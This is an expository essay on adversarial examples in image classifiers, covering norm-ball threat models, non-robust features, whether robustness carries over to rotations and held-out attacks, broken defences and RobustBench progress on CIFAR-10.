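If researchers wanted a solution that would generalise, they should have scored defences on changes that the designers had not trained against. They could have trained on the norm ball and tested on rotations, blur or a different norm. Gilmer and colleagues proposed holding out some kinds of change, which would have done this. The model-problem argument is therefore weakened less by the simplicity of the problem than by researchers' habit of ranking solutions on that problem.

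### An instrument for studying networks

In a footnote to the critique he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow defended research on small changes to inputs as useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about the techniques or shortcomings of deep networks. He also thought it might later matter for security.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues developed this view in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020). Theory cannot yet explain why deep networks work as well as they do, and many researchers had assumed that networks good at human tasks follow roughly human rules. Adversarial examples cast doubt on that assumption. Researchers can also use them to measure how a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels. The size of the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer is the distance from that image to the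 nearest boundary.

This distance is hard to find any other way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that in most random directions the boundary lies far from a typical image, and that only very strong random noise fools most networks. This can be true even when the nearest point on the boundary is close. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and one unit away. Half of all directions lead away from it, and the rest are typically so close to parallel that reaching it takes about √3072, or 55, units.

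Used this way, the norm measures distance to the decision boundary and needs no attacker to justify it. The choice of norm still affects the result, since an input can be far from a network's boundary in one norm and close to it in another. But a measure should be judged by whether it leads to discoveries, and the best-known candidate for such a discovery came from an experiment on wrongly labelled images.

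### Features or bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are easy to fool because they learn patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people cannot see. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change:

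useful: E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

E is the average over images, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not under attack. Suppose photographs of cats contain a faint pattern with a strength of +0.01 and photographs of dogs contain the same pattern at −0.01. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can turn +0.01 into −0.02. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including this one.

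To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and picked a target class, such as "frog".
2. They made a small adversarial change to the image so that an ordinary network classified it as a frog.
3. They saved the altered image with the label "frog", although a person would still see a dog.
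4. They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule that gave all the dogs, for instance, the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of each new network on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
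|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The result with the fixed rule is more surprising, because a network that learned from what people can see would learn to call dogs "frog" and get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so the faint changes labelled "frog" must have contained something that real pictures of frogs also contain.

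This explanation also accounts for why attacks transfer between networks, which had surprised Szegedy and colleagues. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so altering those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

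On this account, a network that relies on a non-robust feature is doing what its designers trained it to do, and the feature counts as a weakness only because people cannot see it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore described adversarial training as imposing human preferences on a network. Their account strengthens the basic-research defence but makes the choice of norm look more arbitrary, because a different set S would make different features non-robust.

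Two critics questioned how much the account explains. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. So at least some adversarial examples are closer to bugs. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaks into the set with random labels, enough for a small amount of test accuracy. This objection is weaker for the set labelled by a fixed rule, where the visible information points to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition admits odd cases, such as a robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new networks could not have learned to classify ordinary images from such combinations, but accepted that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

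In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and tried to separate the two kinds of example. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, it probably exploits a feature of the data. They call it an "adversarial bug" if it changes only the original network's answer.

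The two kinds behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered images, as they had the training images. Examples from standard projected gradient descent kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept it only about 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the original label. On ordinary networks, many of the examples from weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly exploited features. Adversarial training gave some protection against both. The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, which Crawford and colleagues admit will not hold for every design or dataset. They also think the two kinds lie on a spectrum.

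Crawford and colleagues' results support the central experiment of Ilyas and colleagues but weaken a related one. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. They altered each image until an adversarially trained network represented it as it represented a target image, then gave it the target's label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, which suggested that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from the data. Crawford and colleagues also found some robustness, but at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the training set still contained non-robust features.

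### The range of images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used a similar method to study how a network represents a whole class. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They expected the manifold for "cat" to extend in far more directions than the set of real cat photographs.

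To collect samples from the set, they started with an image of random noise. They repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the network's probability for "cat", keeping every pixel value within its valid range, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. Their main measure of the number of directions was the participation ratio:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d = 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, d is about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. With the number of samples used, it gives only a lower bound for a network's set.

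The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, even for a prompt made of random letters.

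Salvatore and colleagues argued that this explains adversarial examples. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a set that extends in nearly every direction should come close to almost any image, including a photograph of a dog. They worked this out for a simplified case, a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

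(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 on average, and the second term allows for its limited size. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20, and only 2 when d is 3,060. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for one with full dimension.

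The simplified case shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 length of about 7, but the largest change the usual budget of 8/255 allows has a length of 1.74. Evidence about real networks therefore had to come from measurement. The hypothesis made two predictions that could have been wrong: more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from a random image.

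Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, and both held. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from random noise to the set was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest. Distances from real photographs were only slightly smaller. The team found the same trends on ImageNet.

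Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to a person, whatever class the network assigned them to. The most robust networks produced some exceptions. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, and all its ratios were above 1,300.

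These results do not show that high dimension causes the weakness, because the 18 networks also differed in design and training. A stronger test would lower the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and check whether robust accuracy rose.

The sampling method also complicates the interpretation. Every search began with random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If an ordinary network needs only a slight change to classify noise as a cat, the samples will stay close to their starting points and keep most of that participation ratio. The short distance and the high dimension could then have the same cause, which would make the two predictions less independent than they seem.

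The 90% threshold may exaggerate the trend. When robust networks classify CIFAR-10 test images correctly, they typically assign the correct class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often assign it 95% or more. The threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach, and some of the extra distance may reflect its lower confidence. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and very noisy pictures, not only in the photographs in a dataset.

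### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed many other causes of adversarial examples. A recent one is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features must share neurons. The table gives a prediction from each of the main rival explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Local linearity | One step along the gradient should fool a network about as well as many small steps. |
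| Non-robust features | Networks should be able to learn to classify ordinary images from attacked images with the attacker's labels. |
| High-dimensional geometry | A classifier that makes even rare ordinary mistakes should have a mistake close to almost every input. |
| Too little data | Networks should need many more training images to become robust than to become accurate. |
| Superposition | Networks whose features overlap more should be easier to attack. |

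The prediction from local linearity has been the least successful. Salvatore and colleagues treat the success of many-step attacks as evidence against it, and Mądry and colleagues' network was indeed less accurate against a twenty-step attack than against a one-step attack.

The best evidence for explaining adversarial examples by high-dimensional geometry comes from an artificial dataset. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker could reliably find mistakes even though the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong. The networks were already about as robust as their error rates allowed, so they could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that such a tight limit applies to photographs. If it did, research on special defences would have been largely misdirected.

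Salvatore and colleagues take their results as evidence that non-robust features are not the full explanation, because robust networks reduce the dimension of the entire set rather than just ignoring particular patterns. But a network that ignored thousands of faint patterns would also need larger changes to random noise before it classified the noise as a cat, and its set might shrink for that reason. The two explanations may describe the same change in different terms, but they suggest different remedies. One would remove particular patterns from what a network learns, and the other would restrict the whole range of images it accepts.

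## Whether robustness inside the ball carries over to other attacks

Supporters of the norm-ball problem expect a network trained only on attacks inside one ball to resist other changes, such as rotations, better than an ordinary network does. Critics expect the gains to disappear soon after the attacker leaves the ball. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reported that the toy problem had disappointed him because defences "do not generalize out of the norm ball". He included certified defences in this criticism because each certificate covers only one ball.

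The answer depends partly on the comparison. Critics tend to compare a network's accuracy against new attacks with its accuracy inside the ball, while supporters tend to compare it with an ordinary network's accuracy against the same attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one who can make every change the defender prepared for, plus others, so some loss of accuracy is expected. Suppose a network is 70% accurate against attacks inside the ball and 20% accurate once the attacker can also rotate the image. It has lost most of its robustness, but it is still an improvement if an ordinary network is 0% accurate against the same attacker.

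### The MNIST network

In 2018, the best candidate for robustness that carries over to other attacks was the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise MNIST digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken its defence by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues tried larger changes that kept the digit readable. When they altered only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack used no information about the network's parameters or training data, and it needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

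Gilmer and colleagues called the background result unsurprising, since Mądry and colleagues had not designed the network to resist such changes. The experiment shows that the network had no robustness to background changes. Because Gilmer and colleagues did not run the same attacks on an ordinary network, the experiment does not show whether training inside the ball had made the network more or less robust to them.

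Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already attacked the same network with changes outside the L-infinity ball. They searched for changes that were small in a combination of the L1 and L2 norms and that made three undefended networks of the same design misclassify digits. They then tested the altered digits on the defended network. When the wrong answer had to score higher by a small margin on the undefended networks, 39.9% of the attacks on 1,000 digits succeeded. A larger margin raised the success rate to 94.5%.

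The largest change to a pixel averaged 0.8 in the weaker version of these attacks and 0.97 in the stronger one, far above the limit of 0.3. Under the convention that Carlini and colleagues later wrote down, the attacks do not count as defeating the defence. Sharma and Chen argued that the altered digits looked cleaner than digits attacked in the L-infinity norm. Projected gradient descent also succeeded almost every time once they let it change each pixel by 0.8, but the total change to an image was then about 270, compared with 34 for their stronger attack.

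In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain how a network trained in this way resists L-infinity attacks. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The network's first layer learns to ignore any value below a threshold close to the attacker's budget, so raising a black pixel to 0.3, the most the attacker can do, has no effect. An attacker with an L2 budget can raise a few pixels well above the threshold. The defence depends on the shape of the L-infinity ball and gives little protection when the ball has a different shape. In their tests, the network was right 11.3% of the time under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

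The same threshold can hide the weakness from gradient-based attacks, because a small change to a black pixel has no effect on the network's output below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks until they used attacks that need no gradients. They then trained a network on all three norms at once, but it also learned to threshold its inputs and was right only about half the time when they tested it properly.

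### Why two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their proof uses artificial data with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features vary randomly but lean slightly towards it. With 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, each predicts the label poorly alone, but their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

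An L-infinity attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can reverse the lean of all the weak features while hardly affecting the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature by moving it from +1 to −1, but spreading that budget over the weak features would move each by only 0.0002. An input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features lean towards −1 could therefore be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. So no classifier can average more than the 50% accuracy of guessing over the two attacks.

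A similar proof covers L-infinity changes and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh warned that real images are far more complicated than these data, so the theorems show that a conflict is possible, not that it must occur with photographs. Their CIFAR-10 experiments found a milder conflict, and robustness carried over in both directions, though much better from L1 to L-infinity than the reverse. An ordinary network scored 0% against both an L-infinity attack with a budget of 4/255 and an L1 attack with a total budget of about 7.8. A network trained only on the L-infinity attack scored 71.0% against it and about 19% against the L1 attack. A network trained only on the L1 attack scored about 66% against it and 53.4% against the L-infinity attack.

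They also trained a network on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image. It scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them, about five points below the best possible result if the norms had not conflicted. This is a good result for a defender who knows both attacks in advance, but it required training on both, and each added attack increases the computation.

A network trained on several kinds of attack can also be less robust when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L-infinity pixel changes and on rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change. On MNIST, the same combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

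### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested rotations and shifts in more detail. Mądry co-wrote the paper, so this test, too, came partly from people who had built the defence. The test allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. It applied 775 combinations to each image and counted the network as right only if it classified the image correctly under all of them. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, networks trained inside the L-infinity ball, and one trained on rotations and shifts.

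| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, training inside the ball made an MNIST network much easier to fool with combined rotations and shifts. Most of the damage came from shifts, since the networks trained with and without the ball did about equally well against rotations alone. On CIFAR-10, the training raised accuracy by about three points against the worst-case rotation and shift, but lowered it by about three points when the rotation and shift were chosen at random. Neither result supports the hope that robustness inside the ball carries over to other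 kinds of change.

Projected gradient descent did not carry over well either. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a search that followed the gradient with respect to the angle and the shift left accuracy at 62.7%. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.1%, and searching the full grid lowered it to 2.8%. Mądry and colleagues had found that searches inside the norm ball reached similar loss values from different starting points. With rotations, the loss has many low local maxima where a search can get stuck, so a researcher who relied on the standard attack would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

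Engstrom and colleagues replaced the norm ball in the min-max formula with the set of permitted rotations and shifts, and approximated the attacker's part by taking the worst of ten random combinations. The network they trained this way, shown in the last row, reached 69.2%. Researchers could therefore reuse the model solution on a new kind of change, even though a network trained for the old kind had gained almost no robustness to the new one.

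### Attacks held out of training

Rotation is only one kind of change, and a fairer test would use several. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, assembled six attacks to use on a network only after its training. One was an L1 attack. The others warped the image, altered it in the compressed form used by JPEG files, or covered it with artificial fog, snow or a pattern of textured noise. In each case, the attacker adjusted the details to do the most damage, which matters because random fog and snow of the same kinds had little effect on the networks.

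An attack can look harmless if it is too weak, or unstoppable if it is too strong. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack at six sizes and compared the results with networks trained on that very attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on the attack)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained specifically against the attack being tested. If a network's accuracies at the six sizes add up to 1.5 and those of the specially trained networks add up to 3, its score is 50. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs in 100 classes, with the training budget in units of 1/255.

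| L-infinity training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

These figures are the best evidence here for carry-over. Training with a budget of a single step more than doubled the average score against attacks not used in training, and lowered ordinary accuracy by only half a percentage point. With a budget of 4, the score tripled. Kang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks, because a score of 42.3 is less than half of what training on each attack would achieve. The average may also overstate carry-over, because two of the attacks resemble the training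 attack more than fog or snow does. The L1 attack stays within its own norm ball, and the JPEG attack uses an L-infinity limit on the compressed image.

The results in the lower half of the table are worse for the norm-ball problem. When the training budget rose from 4 to 16, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average against the other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A leaderboard for L-infinity robustness would rank the network trained at 16 higher, although it is less accurate on ordinary images and easier to fool with other attacks. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that heavy training fits the network to the L-infinity attack at the expense of others. Training in the L2 norm gave a higher average of 50.7, so the choice of ball also affects robustness to attacks outside it.

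### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

A larger ball takes in more kinds of change, but if it is too large, it also contains images with a different correct answer. Goodfellow measured how close MNIST digits of different classes come to each other, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. In the L2 norm, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Turning eight pixels from black to white changes an image by the same distance, √8, and a few bright pixels across the open top of a 4 can make it a 9.

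Goodfellow compared the L2 distance between a 4 and a 9 with the L2 length of random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The noise left the 4 easy to read, but its length was 4.8, more than the distance to the 9. An L2 ball around the 4 large enough to include the noisy version would therefore also include the 9, and a network that was perfectly robust in that ball would have to label the 9 as a 4.

Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 studied it in adversarially trained networks. The attacker changes the correct answer without changing the network's answer, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A forger who adds a stroke to a 4 so that people read a 9 has fooled a network that still reads a 4, but the usual measure of robust accuracy would count the network's answer as a success.

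Two balls can also overlap when neither contains the other's centre. An image halfway between Goodfellow's 4 and 9 is about 1.41 from each in the L2 norm, so it lies in both balls under the L2 budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used on MNIST. No classifier can give it both labels. In the L-infinity norm, the closest pair of digits was 0.76 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap.

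Sharma and Chen tried training the MNIST network with larger L-infinity budgets. With a budget of 0.3, the network classified 91.1% of attacked digits correctly, but with 0.4 it classified only 11.35% of digits correctly, whether or not they were attacked. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was apparently giving the same answer for every image. At 0.5, no network can do better under attack, because the attacker can turn every pixel of any digit the same mid-grey, making images from all ten classes identical.

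This limits the claim by Mangal and colleagues that robustness inside the ball is a minimum requirement for a safe model. The requirement is reasonable only for a ball in which the correct answer never changes. In a larger ball, a model that fully meets the requirement must make mistakes. Defenders cannot avoid this problem by choosing a middle size, because the changes in Gilmer and colleagues' background attack were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also have contained images of other digits.

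The objection is weaker against the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about a third of the change that Sharif and colleagues used to make people misread images. Robustness at that size can still be a sensible requirement when an attacker controls every pixel. But a ball small enough to avoid this objection excludes nearly all the rotations, lines and backgrounds that fooled the networks above.

### Noise, new tasks and visible gradients

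Supporters can also point to benefits that involve no new attacker, such as resistance to noise and other ordinary image corruptions. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. It measured how often a network still classifies an image correctly after a random change inside the ball, rather than the worst possible one. In most cases, adversarial training improved this figure more than methods designed to improve it. Training on random changes did not give comparable protection against attacks, but it kept ordinary accuracy higher.

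That confirms a practical benefit on many kinds of network, but it is weak evidence of carry-over, because a network that gives the correct answer everywhere in a ball must also give it at a random point in the ball. Random changes of a different kind are a harder test. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained inside the ball did slightly worse than ordinary ones on random rotations and shifts.

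Researchers have also credited adversarial training with better transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task serves as the starting point for another. This would be a good reason to use the method, but a network that transfers well can still be easy to fool with a rotation.

Researchers have also claimed that the gradients of robust networks look meaningful to people, so that changing an image to make it "more like a dog" produces visible dog-like features. If so, the training may have taught the network to rely on what people see, and it would be less of a coincidence for robustness to carry over to other attacks. In 2026 experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, however, only the most robust networks turned noise into recognisable animals, and only for a few classes. The effect seems to depend on a level of robustness that few networks had when researchers first made the claim.

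### A contest without a ball

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) proposed testing defences without a norm bound. They designed a contest around one easy question, whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. An attacker could submit any picture, whether altered, drawn from scratch or found, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed one or the other.

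The defender's model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The rules required it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that a defender couldn't win with a model that always abstained. The model could abstain on any attacker's picture, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. By contrast, a model on a norm-ball leaderboard can fail on a third of the test images and still rank first.

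Attackers would get the model's code and parameters, and the organisers would publish successful attack images every week. Any new defence would have to withstand all the images submitted before it. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and attackers would get the rest. Before opening the full contest, the organisers planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. They wanted an open-ended contest afterwards partly because they expected some entrants to beat the warm-up with defences tailored to those three attacks.

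The proposal met most of the objections to the norm ball, but people had to judge every picture, so each team could submit only ten a day. The rules were also poorly suited to measuring whether robustness carries over, because a single mistake was enough to lose. A network trained against attacks inside a norm ball might make half as many mistakes as an ordinary one and still lose just as surely.

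### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to measure partial as well as complete success. Gilmer and colleagues' proposal to hold out whole families of changes is the best starting point, and Kang and colleagues came closest to carrying it out. Researchers would train networks of the same design on the same images, some in the ordinary way and others against attacks within norm balls of several sizes. People not involved in the training would then choose the test attacks, including some that look nothing like faint noise, such as rotations, altered backgrounds and drawn lines. Other people would check that the attacks had not changed the correct answer. For each kind of attack, the researchers would also need a search that does not rely on gradients, since gradient-based search missed most of the harmful rotations.

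The supporters' prediction holds if networks trained inside the ball beat ordinary networks of similar clean accuracy on most held-out attack families, and if networks with higher robust accuracy inside the ball also tend to be more accurate outside it. The critics are right if the gains appear only for changes that resemble small pixel noise, or if the gains shrink as robust accuracy inside the ball improves, as they did in Kang and colleagues' results once the training budget passed 8.

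## Whether the results accumulated

Researchers could make steady progress on the norm-bounded problem even if little of it carried over to other attacks. Their record on the problem itself is mixed. They kept breaking one another's defences, but the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 percentage points between 2017 and 2024.

### Broken defences

Gilmer and colleagues took their count of 18 overstated defences from three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. One of these, written with Anish Athalye, tested the defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini recalled that the vast majority had not made networks more robust. They had only made adversarial examples harder for the standard attacks to find, and slightly modified attacks still found them.

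Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry then spent two months attacking thirteen defences from the next two years. Carlini had expected the field to have undeniably improved, but they broke all thirteen, which brought the total to 31. They had picked defences that looked interesting, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field.

Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack on their own defence, an improvement on earlier papers, which had often shown only that existing attacks failed. But the adaptive attacks were too weak, and the most common fault was the same as in 2018.

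That fault is hiding the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a very small change to the pixel does not affect the output. Every slope is zero, so projected gradient descent makes no progress, and the network seems almost as accurate under attack as on ordinary images.

The adversarial examples still exist, though the test no longer finds them. A change of eight steps, which the usual budget allows, raises 100 to 108, and the defence rounds this to 112. The network now receives a change of 16 steps, twice what the attacker made. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the slopes for the network without the rounding and then trying the altered images on the complete system.

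This fault was well known by 2020, and some designers argued at length that their defences did not have it. Carlini thought they were wrong in every case. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, where a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. If a network scores 60% against an attacker who knows its parameters and 40% against one who does not, the first attack must have missed some failures, because the better-informed attacker could have used the other's method.

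The table compares the first score for each of four defences with a later or stricter one. All four scores are for L-infinity attacks.

| Defence | First score | Later or stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| A cheaper form of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 42.4% |
| MeanSparse, a modification of a trained network, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 68.9% |
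| A defence accepted at a 2024 security conference, MNIST | over 60% | at most 11.35% |

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than theirs, and the conjecture has held up well. The first row shows that AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test, lowered the score by less than two points. Part of that difference may have another cause, because RobustBench's copy of the network has a slightly different clean accuracy (87.1% instead of 87.3%).

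*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports both scores in the second row, the first for a 50-step attack and the second for AutoAttack, so the method's designers corrected themselves. The paper also confirms that training on the fast gradient sign method alone can fail badly. With a budget of 12/255, networks trained this way classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

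*MeanSparse* reported that its method raised a network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a collection of downloadable models, gives the lowest reliable figure for each. It lists the modified network at 68.94%, about two points below the original.

The defence in the last row was supposed to withstand changes of 0.5 to every pixel. After the conference had accepted the paper describing it, Carlini objected in *yet another broken defense* (2024) that this was mathematically impossible. Changes that large let an attacker make all the digits identical, so no network can score above 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set.

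Published attacks can also contain errors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that one attack changed pixels by up to 160/255 when the limit was 8/255. Once the attack stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness.

### Whether the standard test is strong enough

A rising score on a leaderboard is evidence of progress only if the leaderboard's attack finds most of the failures. AutoAttack seems to find most of them in adversarially trained networks. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early version of the leaderboard from about the end of 2020, includes five CIFAR-10 networks whose designers had found more failures than AutoAttack did, by at most 0.06 percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack derived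 from a different formulation of the problem, matched AutoAttack on the best RobustBench models.

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score can mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. They chose combinations of attacks from a larger pool, tested them on 13 defences they had not used in making the choice, and measured how close each combination came to the best result from the whole pool. In the L2 norm, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences, with a limit of 4,000 passes through the network, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the L-infinity norm, it eventually did at least as well on ten.

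These results show that AutoAttack can be improved, but not that the leaderboard is badly wrong. Scionis and colleagues compared attacks over the whole range of budgets, whereas the leaderboard uses a single budget. Cinà and colleagues found that AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent was among the four best attacks when properly implemented.

A new kind of defence is a greater worry because its designers may tune it until AutoAttack fails. Croce and colleagues recognise this risk, which is one reason they accept results from other attacks. AutoAttack is therefore most reliable for networks that resemble those already on the leaderboard.

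### Where the gains came from

Most of the leading CIFAR-10 networks are similar enough for their scores to be compared. The table shows several from RobustBench's rankings for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All are wide residual networks, a standard design for image classification.

| Year | Network and training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' design, CIFAR-10 images only | 87.1% | 44.0% |
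| 2020 | Same design, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| 2020 | Larger network, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Same larger network, additional images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Same larger network, synthetic images added | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Still larger network, more synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that methods improved. Researchers gained about 12 points with the same design and no additional images, mainly by changing how they trained the network. The larger network added about one point and the additional images almost nine. The rows differ in other details of training, so these figures are only rough estimates of how much each change contributed. Still, more than half of the total gain came after researchers began using larger networks and more images.

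Progress also slowed. The best score rose by about 22 points between 2017 and late 2020, but by about eight in the next four years. A network from 2024 still ranked first among RobustBench's downloadable models in May 2026.

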